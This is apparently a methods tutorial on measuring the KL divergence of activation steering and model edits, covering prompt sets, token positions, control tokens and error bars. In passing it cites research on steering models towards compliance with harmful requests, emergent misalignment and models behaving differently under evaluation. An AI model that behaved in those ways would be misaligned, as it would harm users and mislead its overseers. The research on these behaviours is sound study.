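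Méloux and colleagues found rewording less disruptive. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from paraphrased prompt sets had an average overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for circuits from random resamples of the original prompts. But they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement task, where circuits had differed sharply between templates, so the two averages cover different tasks. They also averaged over a whole prompt set before extracting each circuit, which hides differences between individual prompts. The evidence suggests that an average over many wordings can be fairly stable even when the effect varies from one wording to another.

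These studies all compare circuits and don't measure the KL of a residual-stream intervention. Their results probably apply to interventions too, because an intervention acts through the same components, but researchers have yet to measure how much a typical steering vector's KL varies across paraphrases.

### Low KL on ordinary prompts, wrong answers on others

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where the choice of prompts decided whether a change looked harmless. The methods in question edit a fact by changing a model's weights rather than its activations, but the comparison is otherwise the usual one, with the unedited model as the base run.

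They edited one fact at a time and then tested related facts that should have stayed the same. For example, after editing the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, they gave the model the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is". On such prompts, two popular editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, did little damage. They then put the edited fact in front of the same prompt, so that it read "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL. An answer counts as right if the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the answer inserted by the edit.

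| Model | Right answers, ordinary prompts | Right answers, edited fact in front | Increase in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78% | 52% | – |
| Edited with ROME | 76% | 14% | 22 times |
| Edited with MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 31 times |
| Edited by fine-tuning one layer | 71% | 38% | 1.3 times |

The extra sentence in the prompt also makes the unedited model less accurate, so the edit causes only part of the drop in accuracy. KL isolates the edit's effect better than accuracy does because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt. Across the three models in the study, adding the sentence raised KL by a factor of 5 to 31 for ROME and MEMIT, but by a factor of at most 1.6 for fine-tuning.

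Changing the prompts also reversed the ranking of ROME and fine-tuning. In GPT-2 medium, ROME's KL was about a ninth of fine-tuning's on the ordinary prompts, but 1.8 times fine-tuning's when the edited fact came before each prompt. This is probably because ROME's edit acts mainly when the edited subject appears in the text. In another example, after GPT-2 medium was edited to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make it complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

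The ratios are more reliable than the published KL values, which are too small to be in nats. When the edited fact was placed before the prompt, ROME lowered the probability of the right answer minus that of the inserted answer from 0.08 to −0.38 on average in GPT-2 XL. That change requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.23, and so by Pinsker's inequality a KL of at least 0.106 nats, but the published figure is 0.000033. Averaging over the 50,257 vocabulary tokens instead of summing would explain the discrepancy and would put the true figure near 1.7 nats, without affecting the ratios.

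### What neutral prompts can measure

Neutral text is still a reasonable choice because KL on unrelated text measures collateral change, meaning change the experimenter doesn't want. For example, an experimenter who steers a model towards honesty wants to change its answers to some questions without changing its account of the French Revolution. Sadeghi and Becker set their KL budgets on neutral Wikipedia sentences for this reason. Using a public corpus also makes results easier to reproduce and prevents the experimenter from picking prompts that make the method look better.

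But a low KL on neutral text shows only that the intervention changes the model's predictions little on similar text. Even there, the average can hide rare large shifts. A behaviour that the text never elicits can also change without affecting the KL. Safety behaviour is an important example. Ong and colleagues cite several studies in which steering towards harmless goals, such as a writing style, unintentionally weakened it.

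A low KL divergence on neutral prompts supports the claim that an intervention has little effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text. To claim that the intervention has no side effects, a researcher also needs to test prompts where side effects would appear.

### Choosing and describing a prompt set

The choice of prompts should start from the population of texts that the claim is about. For most interventions, this means reporting separate results for at least three prompt sets: neutral text, prompts that call up the target behaviour, and prompts close to the target on which the model should not change. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found the damage on the third kind of prompt, which they made by adding one sentence to existing prompts. A similar change may work for steering, for instance mentioning the steered concept before an unrelated question.

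Each question should appear in several wordings, as in Liu and Chu's design. If every factual question uses one template and every opinion question another, nobody can tell whether a difference in KL comes from the content or the wording. Using every template with every question separates their effects.

For an intervention on an SAE feature, it is useful to report the share of texts where the feature is active, the mean KL on those texts, and, if the intervention also changes the vector on other texts, the mean KL on those. Readers can then calculate the mean for any mixture of the two groups. Researchers comparing two interventions can also recompute the mean KL under many random weightings of the prompts, as Ailem and colleagues did with their own averages to check robustness. If the ranking of the interventions reverses under plausible weights, neither has the lower KL in general.

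The experimenter should choose the prompts before seeing any KL values. Searching for the prompts with the highest KL is a good way to find problems, but it estimates the worst case, so a paper should not include those prompts in the mean. Reading the ten or so prompts with the largest shifts also helps, since they often share something the experimenter didn't anticipate.

A description of the prompt set should then let someone else build a similar one. It needs:

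- the source of the texts, their number and their length in tokens
- any filters, such as keeping only questions that the model answers correctly
- the templates, including any chat formatting
- the token at which the experimenter reads the prediction
- the mean, the median, a high percentile and the share of prompts above a stated threshold, for each set

For intervention B, a report of this kind might read: "On 2,000 random web passages of 128 tokens, the mean KL at the last token was 0.02 nats and the median was 0. The KL exceeded 0.1 nats on 20 passages, all of which contained a date." Readers can learn from the last clause where to expect the intervention to matter, which they could not learn from the mean.

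## How the choice of token position changes the result

Even with the prompts fixed, the experimenter must choose which token position's residual stream to change and which position to read the prediction from. A 128-token passage has 128 options for each, or 16,384 combinations. A change can't affect earlier tokens, so only the 8,256 combinations where the prediction is read at or after the changed position can give a KL above zero, and the value may differ among them.

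The experiments described so far used different token positions. Heimersheim and Mendel intervened and measured the effect only at the last token, while Lee and Heimersheim did both at every token. For each text, Sadeghi and Becker compared only the next-token distribution after a complete neutral sentence. With chat models, researchers often compare predictions for the first token of the response, or for every token of a fixed response that they feed to both runs.

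Papers can describe the same KL measurement using token positions that differ by one. The model predicts the first response token at the last prompt token, so "KL at the last prompt token" and "KL for the first response token" can refer to the same number. A paper should specify which token's predicted probabilities it compares.

Whether an effect appears can depend on the token position where it is measured. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same short text into a conversation as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message, and looked for differences in 25 open-weight models. In one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the internal vectors distinguished the model's own message from the others in every layer at the last token of the prompt, but in no layer at the tokens of the message itself. Comparing next-token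 predictions only at the message's tokens would miss this difference.

### How a change at one token reaches later ones

At the changed token itself, all the later blocks work on the altered vector. Other tokens can receive the change only through attention. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write out the computation for one attention head. The head turns the vector of each available token i into a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the vector of the token that is reading into a query q. The weight on token i and the head's output o are

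wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √m) / Σₛ exp(q · kₛ / √m)

o = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

where m is the number of dimensions in a key. If W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce keys and values, adding αd to token i's vector changes its key by αW_K d and its value by αW_V d. For small α, differentiating the output gives

Δo ≈ αwᵢ [ W_V d + (vᵢ − o)(q · W_K d) / √m ]

The first term in the bracket is the change in the information that token i supplies, and the second is the change in how much attention it receives. Both are multiplied by wᵢ, so in a head that gives token i 2% of its attention, a change at that token has a fiftieth of the effect it would have at full attention. The total effect also depends on the layer. Intermediate tokens can pick up a change made in an early layer and pass it on through the many attention blocks that follow. A change after the last attention block affects only the prediction at that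 token.

Steering at a single token can affect much later output. Zhu and Zhu steered only the final prompt token of OLMo 3 7B, and the model began its answer to a dangerous request with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. In maths problems, steering for one to five tokens also affected how the model formatted its final answer after it had reasoned. Zhu and Zhu could not tell whether the altered vectors or the words already generated carried the effect forward. Teacher forcing would help to separate the two, because when both runs read the same text, any KL at a late response token, such as the 300th, must come through attention to the altered vectors.

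### Changing every token

A last-token test misses everything that changes at earlier tokens would have contributed, including the way these contributions combine. Let Δᵢ be the logit changes at the read position that come from changing token i alone. For small changes they add up, and the small-change formula becomes

KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ Varₚ(Δᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ₖ Covₚ(Δᵢ, Δₖ)

The first sum is the total from changing one token at a time and adding the KL divergences. The covariances appear only when the tokens change together.

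Suppose the base run splits the next-token probability evenly between two tokens. Intervening at the last position shifts their logit difference by 0.4, and intervening at any one of nine earlier positions shifts it by 0.1 in the same direction. The last position alone gives a KL of 0.020 nats, and the KLs from the ten separate interventions add up to 0.031. If the shifts add, intervening at all ten positions at once shifts the logit difference by 1.3 and gives a KL of 0.20 nats, ten times the result for the last position alone.

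Contributions from different positions tend to be correlated in this way when the experimenter adds the same vector everywhere, as in most steering. If each token gets a fresh random direction, the covariances average out to about zero, and the expected KL stays near 0.031. A steering vector can therefore produce a larger KL than this control just because it is the same at every token, and the gap grows with the number of positions. Drawing one random direction and adding it at every token avoids this problem. Gurnee addressed the same concern about SAE errors by altering only one token per passage.

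Text quality gives a rough idea of how much the positions matter. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) steered a Gemma and a Llama model at four sets of positions and recorded the lowest strength at which most of the 32-token outputs became incoherent, as judged by another language model:

| Steered positions | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
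| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The strengths are round numbers, which suggests they came from a coarse grid, and incoherence is a different measure from KL. Still, the strengths differ by a factor of 17 in Gemma and 27 in Llama, so a strength curve from a last-token experiment is a poor guide to the effect of steering every token at the same strength.

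Zhu and Zhu derived a conversion between the two designs. Adding strength λ at a set S of tokens has about the same effect on a head's output as adding strength β at a single token j, if

β = λ × (Σ wᵢ over S) / wⱼ

If 20 steered tokens share 40% of a head's attention and the last of them gets 5%, steering only the last token needs eight times the strength to match. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering 128 positions at strength 0.1 with steering one position at several strengths, and the predicted strength gave the closest match. But attention weights differ between heads and between read positions, so no single strength can match the all-token intervention everywhere. The conversion also ignores how repeated steering changes the vectors of later tokens.

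The effect of steering depends on which tokens are steered, not only how many. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) varied which generated tokens they steered while keeping the vector, the strength and the fraction of steered tokens fixed. Choosing the tokens whose activations were least aligned with the target behaviour changed the behaviour more than the other selection rules they compared.

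### KL along a fixed response

The KL is often highest at the start of a response. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 7B towards compliance or JSON output. They computed the KL between the original and steered models at each token of fixed responses, including 125 harmful answers written by Mistral 7B. The KL was largest in the first few tokens, especially on harmful prompts, and then quickly settled at a lower level.

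The choice of text probably accounts for part of this shape. A chat model normally begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so the steered and original runs are most likely to differ at the first tokens. Once the fixed text has begun to comply, both runs are continuing a compliant answer, and their predictions differ less. If Xiong and colleagues had used the original model's refusals as the fixed text, the KL might have stayed high for longer, because the steered run would have been continuing a refusal it was unlikely to generate, but they did not test this. A low KL at the fiftieth token also doesn't mean that steering would leave the fiftieth token of a real answer unchanged, since in free generation the two texts may have diverged long before.

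Comparisons between trained models show a similar profile. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a model trained on human preferences between pairs of answers with its reference model, and found that KL was high in the early tokens and fell as the response went on. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for correct answers. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was highest near the beginning, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. Individual responses were much less regular, with large divergences scattered throughout.

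### Place in the response or uncertainty?

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a different result in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They too compared two trained models, Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning, without intervening on the residual stream. The base model wrote 16 answers to each of 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and the RL-trained model computed its own next-token distribution at every position of those answers. Zhang and colleagues labelled the 10% of positions with the largest KL as high-KL and tried to predict them from the base model alone.

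Each predictor was evaluated by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random high-KL position above a random other position. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Predictor | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the base model's distribution | 0.945 | 0.960 |
| Probability of its top token | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Six measurements combined | 0.969 | 0.980 |
| Relative position in the response | 0.547 | 0.572 |
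| Rank of the sampled token | 0.531 | 0.535 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero when one token has all the probability. The base model's entropy predicted very well which positions had high KL, while a token's place in the response barely helped to predict them.

These AUROCs make the predictors look more useful than they would be in practice. At a threshold that catches 90% of the high-KL positions, only 54–62% of the flagged positions have a high KL. The AUROC also depends on how positions are labelled. On a separate set of 1,324 maths problems, Zhang and colleagues labelled the positions where the trained model's probability for the sampled token had fallen most relative to the base model's. With this label, the best single predictor reached an AUROC of only 0.63, while entropy reached 0.95 on the same data with the KL label.

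KL can peak early in an answer even when the AUROC for position is near 0.5, because the peak covers few tokens. The base model's answers to AIME problems averaged 3,248 tokens. If the first ten tokens of an answer that long all had a high KL, they would make up only about 3% of its roughly 325 high-KL positions.

Zhang and colleagues also had the base model write answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's whenever the two models' top tokens differed. The first token was replaced in all 1,920 answers, always by "Alright". Replacements made up 6.0% of the tokens in the first tenth of the answers, fell to a low of 3.1% in the eighth tenth, and rose to 3.8% in the last. They were nearly twice as common in the first tenth as in the second half. But predicting replacements from position alone, using the rates in all ten parts, gives an AUROC of about 0.55, which is between the two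 values that Zhang and colleagues found for high-KL positions.

Token position is also hard to separate from uncertainty, because the base model's first tokens were uncertain. Its 16 answers to the same problem had 15.6 different openings on average. Xiong and colleagues did not report the original model's entropy, so we can't tell from their profile how much of the early peak comes from uncertainty.

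It is an open question whether uncertainty predicts high-KL positions equally well for residual-stream interventions. It probably helps when the intervention is weak, because the same logit change gives a small KL where the base run is confident. But a strong steering vector can overturn a confident prediction, and a refusal may be one. Reinforcement learning sometimes overturns confident predictions too. In one of the trained models in *Sparse but Critical*, the base model had been confident at many of the high-divergence positions, while in another it had been uncertain at most of them.

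### Control tokens and fixed openings

A chat template adds special tokens to a conversation to mark where each turn begins and ends. These and similar tokens, such as the markers around a model's reasoning, are called control tokens. They can carry a good deal of the information about how the model should behave, so a paper that reports changing "all tokens" should say whether it included them.

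*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), a study of how chat training changes a model, shows how much template tokens matter. It approximated a chat model's activations by keeping them at template tokens and replacing the rest with activations from the base model, the version before chat training. The KL from the real chat model was 0.239 nats over the full response and 0.507 over the first nine tokens. These values were equal to or slightly lower than those from using half of the most chat-specific learned features.

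The study left the first response token out of both figures. The model predicts that token from a template token, where the approximation used the chat model's own activation, so the KL there would have been almost zero by construction. Including it would have made the approximation look better than it was.

A nearly fixed first token can also hide an effect. If a format requires every response to start with the same marker or an opening brace, the base run gives that token a probability close to 1, and many interventions will barely change it. The first informative prediction comes one or more tokens later. With a base model, a large KL at the first token partly measures familiarity with the chat format, because the model was not trained on the template. In Zhang and colleagues' replacement experiment, the base model's top choice for the first token was "Assistant" in 42.8% of answers, which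 suggests that it was continuing the template instead of answering.

The first token still matters. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. Reporting the first token's KL separately is better than dropping it.

Li and colleagues feed the model the same message in every version of the conversation (teacher forcing). At each token of the message, they delete the control tokens from the next-token distribution and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. They skip the last token, where the natural continuation is the marker that ends the turn, and take the median KL over the remaining positions.

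They used the same measure to test an intervention in seven combinations of model and reasoning mode. In the model's own message, they replaced the residual-stream vectors' components along eight fitted directions per layer with those from the user's version of the message. This removed 74–94% of the KL between the two versions, while replacing the components along eight random directions removed 3–8%.

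Deleting the control tokens discards a definite part of the KL. Let c be their total probability in the base run and c′ in the perturbed run. Then

KL = [ c ln(c/c′) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − c′)) ] + (1 − c) KL(ordinary tokens) + c KL(control tokens)

The bracket measures the shift between control tokens and ordinary text, and the last two terms compare the rescaled distributions within each group. Li and colleagues keep only KL(ordinary tokens), which suits their question about how a model continues a message but would suit a study of response length badly. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of ending the turn from 0.01 to 0.5 and leaves the proportions among the other tokens unchanged. The full KL is 0.64 nats, but the KL after deletion is zero, even though the model would now stop there half the time. Reporting both the bracket and the ordinary-token KL shows that the balance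 between control tokens and ordinary text changed while the proportions among ordinary tokens did not.

### Averages over positions

Suppose an intervention on a 200-token response gives a KL of 2 nats for the first token, 0.5 for each of the next four and 0.005 for each of the other 195. The mean is 0.025 nats, the median is 0.005, and the mean over the first five tokens is 0.8. If the response were 1,000 tokens long and the additional tokens also had a KL of 0.005, the overall mean would fall to 0.009, while the mean over the first five tokens would still be 0.8. The mean over a whole response therefore depends on the response's length as well as the size of the effect.

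The median has the opposite weakness. *Sparse but Critical* reports near-zero divergence at more than 83% of positions for one trained model and more than 98% for another, so the median is near zero however large the divergence is at the remaining positions. The median is a reasonable choice for Li and colleagues, who wanted the typical difference along a short message, but it would miss a steering vector that acts only on the opening of a response.

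If the base run wrote the text, summing KL(base || perturbed) over token positions and averaging over many such texts estimates the KL between the two runs' distributions over whole responses. The penalty of Entesari and colleagues is the same sum with the two runs' roles swapped. Summing the KLs over a third model's answers, like those of Xiong and colleagues, does not give the KL between response distributions in either direction.

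### Showing KL beside entropy

The most informative report is a plot of KL against read position, with the base run's entropy drawn beside it. Both are in nats. The first 20 or so tokens deserve individual points, and the rest can share bins. Three positions from an invented response, each with only two possible tokens, show why the entropy belongs in the plot:

| Position | Base run | Perturbed run | Base entropy | KL | Change in logit difference |
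|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or comply | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 | −4.33 |
| Choice between two synonyms | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.020 | −0.41 |
| Second half of a word | 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.998 / 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.0003 | −0.69 |

At the first position, the KL is high although the entropy is low, so the intervention has overturned a confident prediction. At the second, it has slightly shifted a prediction that was already uncertain. At the third, the KL is about 65 times smaller than at the second, although the logits moved further. Because the entropy is low there, the small KL is not evidence that the intervention did nothing.

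The same data can be used to separate the effect of position from the effect of uncertainty. The experimenter sorts tokens into bins by base entropy and compares early and late tokens within each bin. If early tokens still have a higher KL than equally uncertain late ones, the intervention acts more strongly at the start of a response.

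## Error bars over prompts and over random draws

An average KL comes from a sample of prompts, and another sample would have given a different average. Many experiments also involve random choices, such as 50 random directions that serve as a control. A common mistake is to run all the directions on a few prompts and compute the error bar from all the runs as if they were independent. Twenty prompts and 50 directions make 1,000 runs, so the error bar looks tiny, but the experiment still contains only 20 prompts. If those prompts are unusually sensitive, running more directions on them won't reveal it.

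### Prompt effects and draw effects

Call each random choice a draw, and let KLᵢⱼ be the KL on prompt i with draw j. A simple model splits it into four parts:

KLᵢⱼ = μ + Pᵢ + Dⱼ + Rᵢⱼ

Here μ is the mean KL over all the prompts and draws the experimenter could have sampled. The prompt effect Pᵢ is prompt i's KL, averaged over draws, minus μ, and the draw effect Dⱼ is draw j's KL, averaged over prompts, minus μ. The remainder Rᵢⱼ exists because some draws affect some prompts more than others. It contains no measurement noise apart from rounding error, because the model computes its next-token probabilities deterministically.

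If the experimenter runs each of m draws on each of n prompts, the variance of the overall average is

s_P²/n + s_D²/m + s_R²/(nm)

where s_P, s_D and s_R are the standard deviations of the prompt effects, the draw effects and the remainder. The prompt term does not contain m. A prompt's effect is the same number in all m of its runs, so averaging over draws leaves it in place.

For example, an experiment with n = 20 prompts and m = 50 random draws might have a mean KL of 0.20 nats and standard deviations of 0.10 for prompts, 0.02 for draws and 0.05 for the remainder. The variance of the mean is then 0.01/20 + 0.0004/50 + 0.0025/1,000 = 0.0005 + 0.000008 + 0.0000025 ≈ 0.00051, which gives a standard error of 0.023 nats. Prompts account for 98% of that variance.

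Two shortcuts greatly underestimate the error. Averaging over the prompts for each draw and using the spread of the 50 averages gives 0.003, which omits prompt-to-prompt variation because all 50 averages use the same 20 prompts. Pooling the runs and dividing their standard deviation (about 0.114) by √1,000 gives 0.004. A 95% interval built from the pooled error would contain μ only about 24% of the time.

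| Design | Runs | Pooled error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, 50 draws | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| 20 prompts, 500 draws | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| 200 prompts, 50 draws | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 2,000 prompts, 1 draw | 2,000 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 prompts, a fresh draw for each | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Using ten times as many draws hardly reduces the actual error, but it shrinks the pooled error, so the pooled 95% interval contains μ only 8% of the time. Using ten times as many prompts cuts the actual error to a third. In the design with one draw, nearly all the error comes from that draw, so adding prompts hardly reduces it.

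The pooled error is correct when every run has its own prompt and its own draw. This design also gives the smallest error for 1,000 runs, but we can't tell from it how much of the variation comes from prompts. Using 500 prompts with two fresh draws each raises the error only to 0.005, and we can then estimate the prompts' share of the variation from the difference between the two draws on each prompt.

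Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in simulations of a different task, in which language models score a set of items. With one prompt wording, one scoring model and one sampling temperature, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 42% to 7% as the number of items grew, because the errors from those three choices did not shrink. Sampling three wordings and allowing for the variation between them raised the share to around 55%, and adding three scoring models raised it to about 85%.

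### How large prompt effects are

In the example, the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, a ratio that Méloux and colleagues often found for exact patching effects. Their calculation involved no random draws, so all the variation in their effects came from the prompts. They conclude that a component's causal effect is a random variable that depends on the prompt pair, not a fixed property of the component. Their scores compared the probabilities or logits of particular answers, so the ratio may differ for KL.

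When the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 20 prompts has a standard error of 11% of the mean, and reducing that to 5% takes 100 prompts. Fast methods that estimate the same effects from gradients are noisier. Méloux and colleagues compared one such method with the exact calculation and found that its standard deviation often exceeded the mean. In those cases, a standard error of 5% takes more than 400 prompts, not counting any systematic error in the approximation.

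### Which population each error bar describes

The three ways of computing the error in the 20-by-50 experiment apply to different claims:

| Spread used | Standard error | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Between the 50 draw averages | 0.003 | The same 20 prompts with new draws |
| Between the 20 prompt averages | 0.022 | New prompts with the same 50 draws |
| Both | 0.023 | New prompts with new draws |

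An error of 0.003 is valid if the 20 prompts are the only ones that matter, for instance because an application sends the model nothing else. Most papers make a broader claim, so they have to treat their prompts as a sample. Even then, the error bar covers only new prompts from the same source, so one computed from web passages gives no information about chat questions.

Whether the error bar should include variation across random draws also depends on the claim. A claim about the KL of a steering vector that has already been fitted needs an error bar over prompts but not over draws, because the vector is fixed. A claim that the vector disturbs the model more than random directions do is about random directions in general, so the experimenter must sample those too. Testing one random direction on 2,000 prompts estimates that direction's KL precisely, but the estimate for random directions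 in general still has an error of 0.020.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes this mistake for generated text, where researchers often take one sampled answer as representative of everything a prompt might produce. It treats repeated samples as a separate random factor, so that sampling variation is not attributed to the prompt.

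Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to declare a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions in advance, and every score is an average over both. In one example, the experimenter replaces a random subset of a model's internal variables with their values from another run. Replacing each variable with probability 0.1 tests an explanation of the model under mild changes, while a probability of 0.5 tests it under severe ones, so the two results estimate different quantities. The basic procedure samples a new input and a new intervention for every test, as in the last row of the table of designs.

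### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists ran into this problem decades before language models. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark made famous in 1973. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well on average. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results would replicate with new participants and the same words, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general.

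Each experimenter's test allowed for differences between people but ignored differences between words, treating 20 words as if they were the whole population (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025, *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*). Statisticians call an effect fixed if it is the same across the population of interest and random if it varies from one sampled item to another. Clark called the mistake of treating words as fixed the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Testing more participants on the same words only makes an accidental difference between the word lists look more significant. In a KL experiment, prompts correspond to words and random draws correspond to participants.

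Ball and colleagues showed that the fallacy affects evaluations of language models. They asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a random list of 20 words. It answered correctly 48.2% of the time when the lists contained "mango" and "peach", but 29.6% of the time when they contained "airedale" and "aspidistra". Each figure comes from 500 new lists, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points by the usual formula. That margin accounts for variation between lists that use the same pair of words, so it doesn't describe how well GPT-4 counts words in general.

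Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, turned the idea into a set of formulas for benchmarks. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

( variance between questions + variance between answers to one question / K ) / n

The formula has the same structure as the one for KL, with no separate draw term because the model samples each answer independently. In Miller's example, where the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice lowers the variance by a third, and more repeats can lower it by at most two thirds. Scoring next-token probabilities instead of sampled answers reaches that limit without repeats. Next-token KL has the same advantage because it compares whole distributions rather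 than sampled tokens.

Miller also measured the effect of ignoring groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. The usual formula, which ignores this grouping, gave a standard error of 0.44 for a model's score. Accounting for the grouping raised it to 1.34, about three times as large.

### Computing the error

For a comparison between an intervention and a control, the procedure has five steps:

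1. Decide what counts as one independent unit. It is usually a text, but texts that share a question, scenario or source document belong in one group.
2. Average the KL over tokens and draws within each unit, separately for each condition.
3. Subtract the control's average from the intervention's average, unit by unit.
4. Estimate the error from the spread of these differences across units, or by resampling whole units.
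5. If the claim is about random directions as a class, add the variation between draws.

Step 1 matters because a dataset can have far more rows than independent observations. For example, the 2 million tokens in the GPT-2 experiments of Gurnee and of Lee and Heimersheim come from far fewer passages. If a passage has 128 tokens and the KLs of any two of them have a correlation of 0.05, the true standard error is √(1 + 127 × 0.05) = 2.7 times the one calculated by treating tokens as independent. Keeping all the tokens of a passage together avoids having to estimate the correlation.

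Repeating a run on identical inputs adds no information. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, switched off small sets of attention heads in Pythia-410M to find those through which the counts of two symbols in a prompt influence the answer. They tested four ways of ordering the symbols, but three produce only one prompt for each pair of counts, so repeated runs for the same counts used identical inputs. Their new method for choosing the heads scored 0.006 to 0.039 higher than a simpler one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They gave a confidence interval only for the fourth ordering, which is random and so supplies different prompts. The gain there was 0.039, with an interval of 0.015 to 0.065.

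Pairing by prompt (step 3) helps because prompts affect both conditions in similar ways. Where the base run is uncertain about the next token, almost any perturbation produces a larger KL. Suppose the KLs for the steering vector and the control both have a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, with a correlation of 0.9. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.10 × √(2 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.045. With 20 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.010 with pairing and 0.032 without. A difference of 0.04 nats would be four standard errors with pairing and about 1.3 without.

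Miller's sample-size formula also applies to these differences. Detecting a true difference δ 80% of the time, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, takes about 7.85 s²/δ² prompts, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. With s = 0.045 and δ = 0.02, this is about 40 prompts. Without pairing, each condition would need about 390 prompts of its own.

### Resampling whole prompts

The usual way to carry out step 4 is the cluster bootstrap. From n prompts, the analyst picks n at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst includes all the tokens, draws and conditions for each chosen prompt, recomputes the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the values is the confidence interval. *First-Order Steering* (2026) does this for steered text, with 2,000 repetitions, keeping every generation from each chosen prompt.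 *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) resamples whole scenarios, because paraphrases and repeated questions about one scenario are not independent, and it resamples paired conditions together.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a model that gives harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on narrow bad advice. Nadaf repeated the training while removing a group of directions from the residual stream on every forward pass. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random group of the same size left it at 27.5%.

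Each of these conditions had 2,100 answers but only 83 distinct prompts. Resampling prompts gave an interval of 21.3% to 34.6% for the unmodified training, while treating the answers as independent would have given a margin of about ±2 percentage points. The intervention's effect is large enough that either interval supports it, but a 5-point difference between two conditions would look significant with the narrower interval and might not with the wider one.

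The unit of analysis also changed the estimate. Eight of the prompts had 50 answers in each of three training runs, and the other 75 had four per run, so the eight supplied 57% of the answers. Weighting prompts equally gives 27.7%, and weighting answers equally gives 23.0%. Averaging within prompts first, as in step 2, keeps a few heavily sampled prompts from dominating the estimate.

In another test, Nadaf found that any selective effect of a removal was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, based on 195 rows of data from 75 prompts. When analyzed by prompt, the data could no longer rule out a larger effect, and Nadaf reports only that the test did not find one.

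Small numbers of prompts cause problems for the bootstrap too. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 1,680 generations from 20 items. A standard test of one effect on harmful answers gave a p-value of 0.025, and the cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. The effect had the same direction in almost all the resamples, but in a few, harmful answers hardly varied, which made the error estimates unstable. The paper keeps the smaller p-value as its main result. That choice is debatable because 20 items are few for either method, and more items would have helped more than more generations.

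*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites simulations in which standard errors with a small-sample correction were more accurate than the bootstrap when questions came in groups. For a simple average over 20 prompts, the corresponding correction is to calculate the 95% confidence interval by multiplying the standard error by 2.09, from the t-distribution, instead of 1.96.

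Step 5 needs one more formula. Let V_P be the variance of the n prompt averages and V_D the variance of the m draw averages. Then

standard error² = V_P/n + V_D/m − s_R²/(nm)

The formula subtracts a term because both variances include the remainder. In the example, V_P/n alone gives an error of 0.0224 and the full formula gives 0.0226. The prompt averages are therefore enough when the experiment has many draws and the draws differ little. Otherwise the analyst can use the full formula, or resample prompts and draws separately in each repetition, which slightly overstates the error. The analyst can also fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variances of prompts and draws together and handles missing combinations better.

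Random draws can also be training runs. Resampling prompts does not capture how much results would vary if the models were retrained, so Nadaf added a term for the variance between training seeds to the intervals for comparisons of separately trained models.

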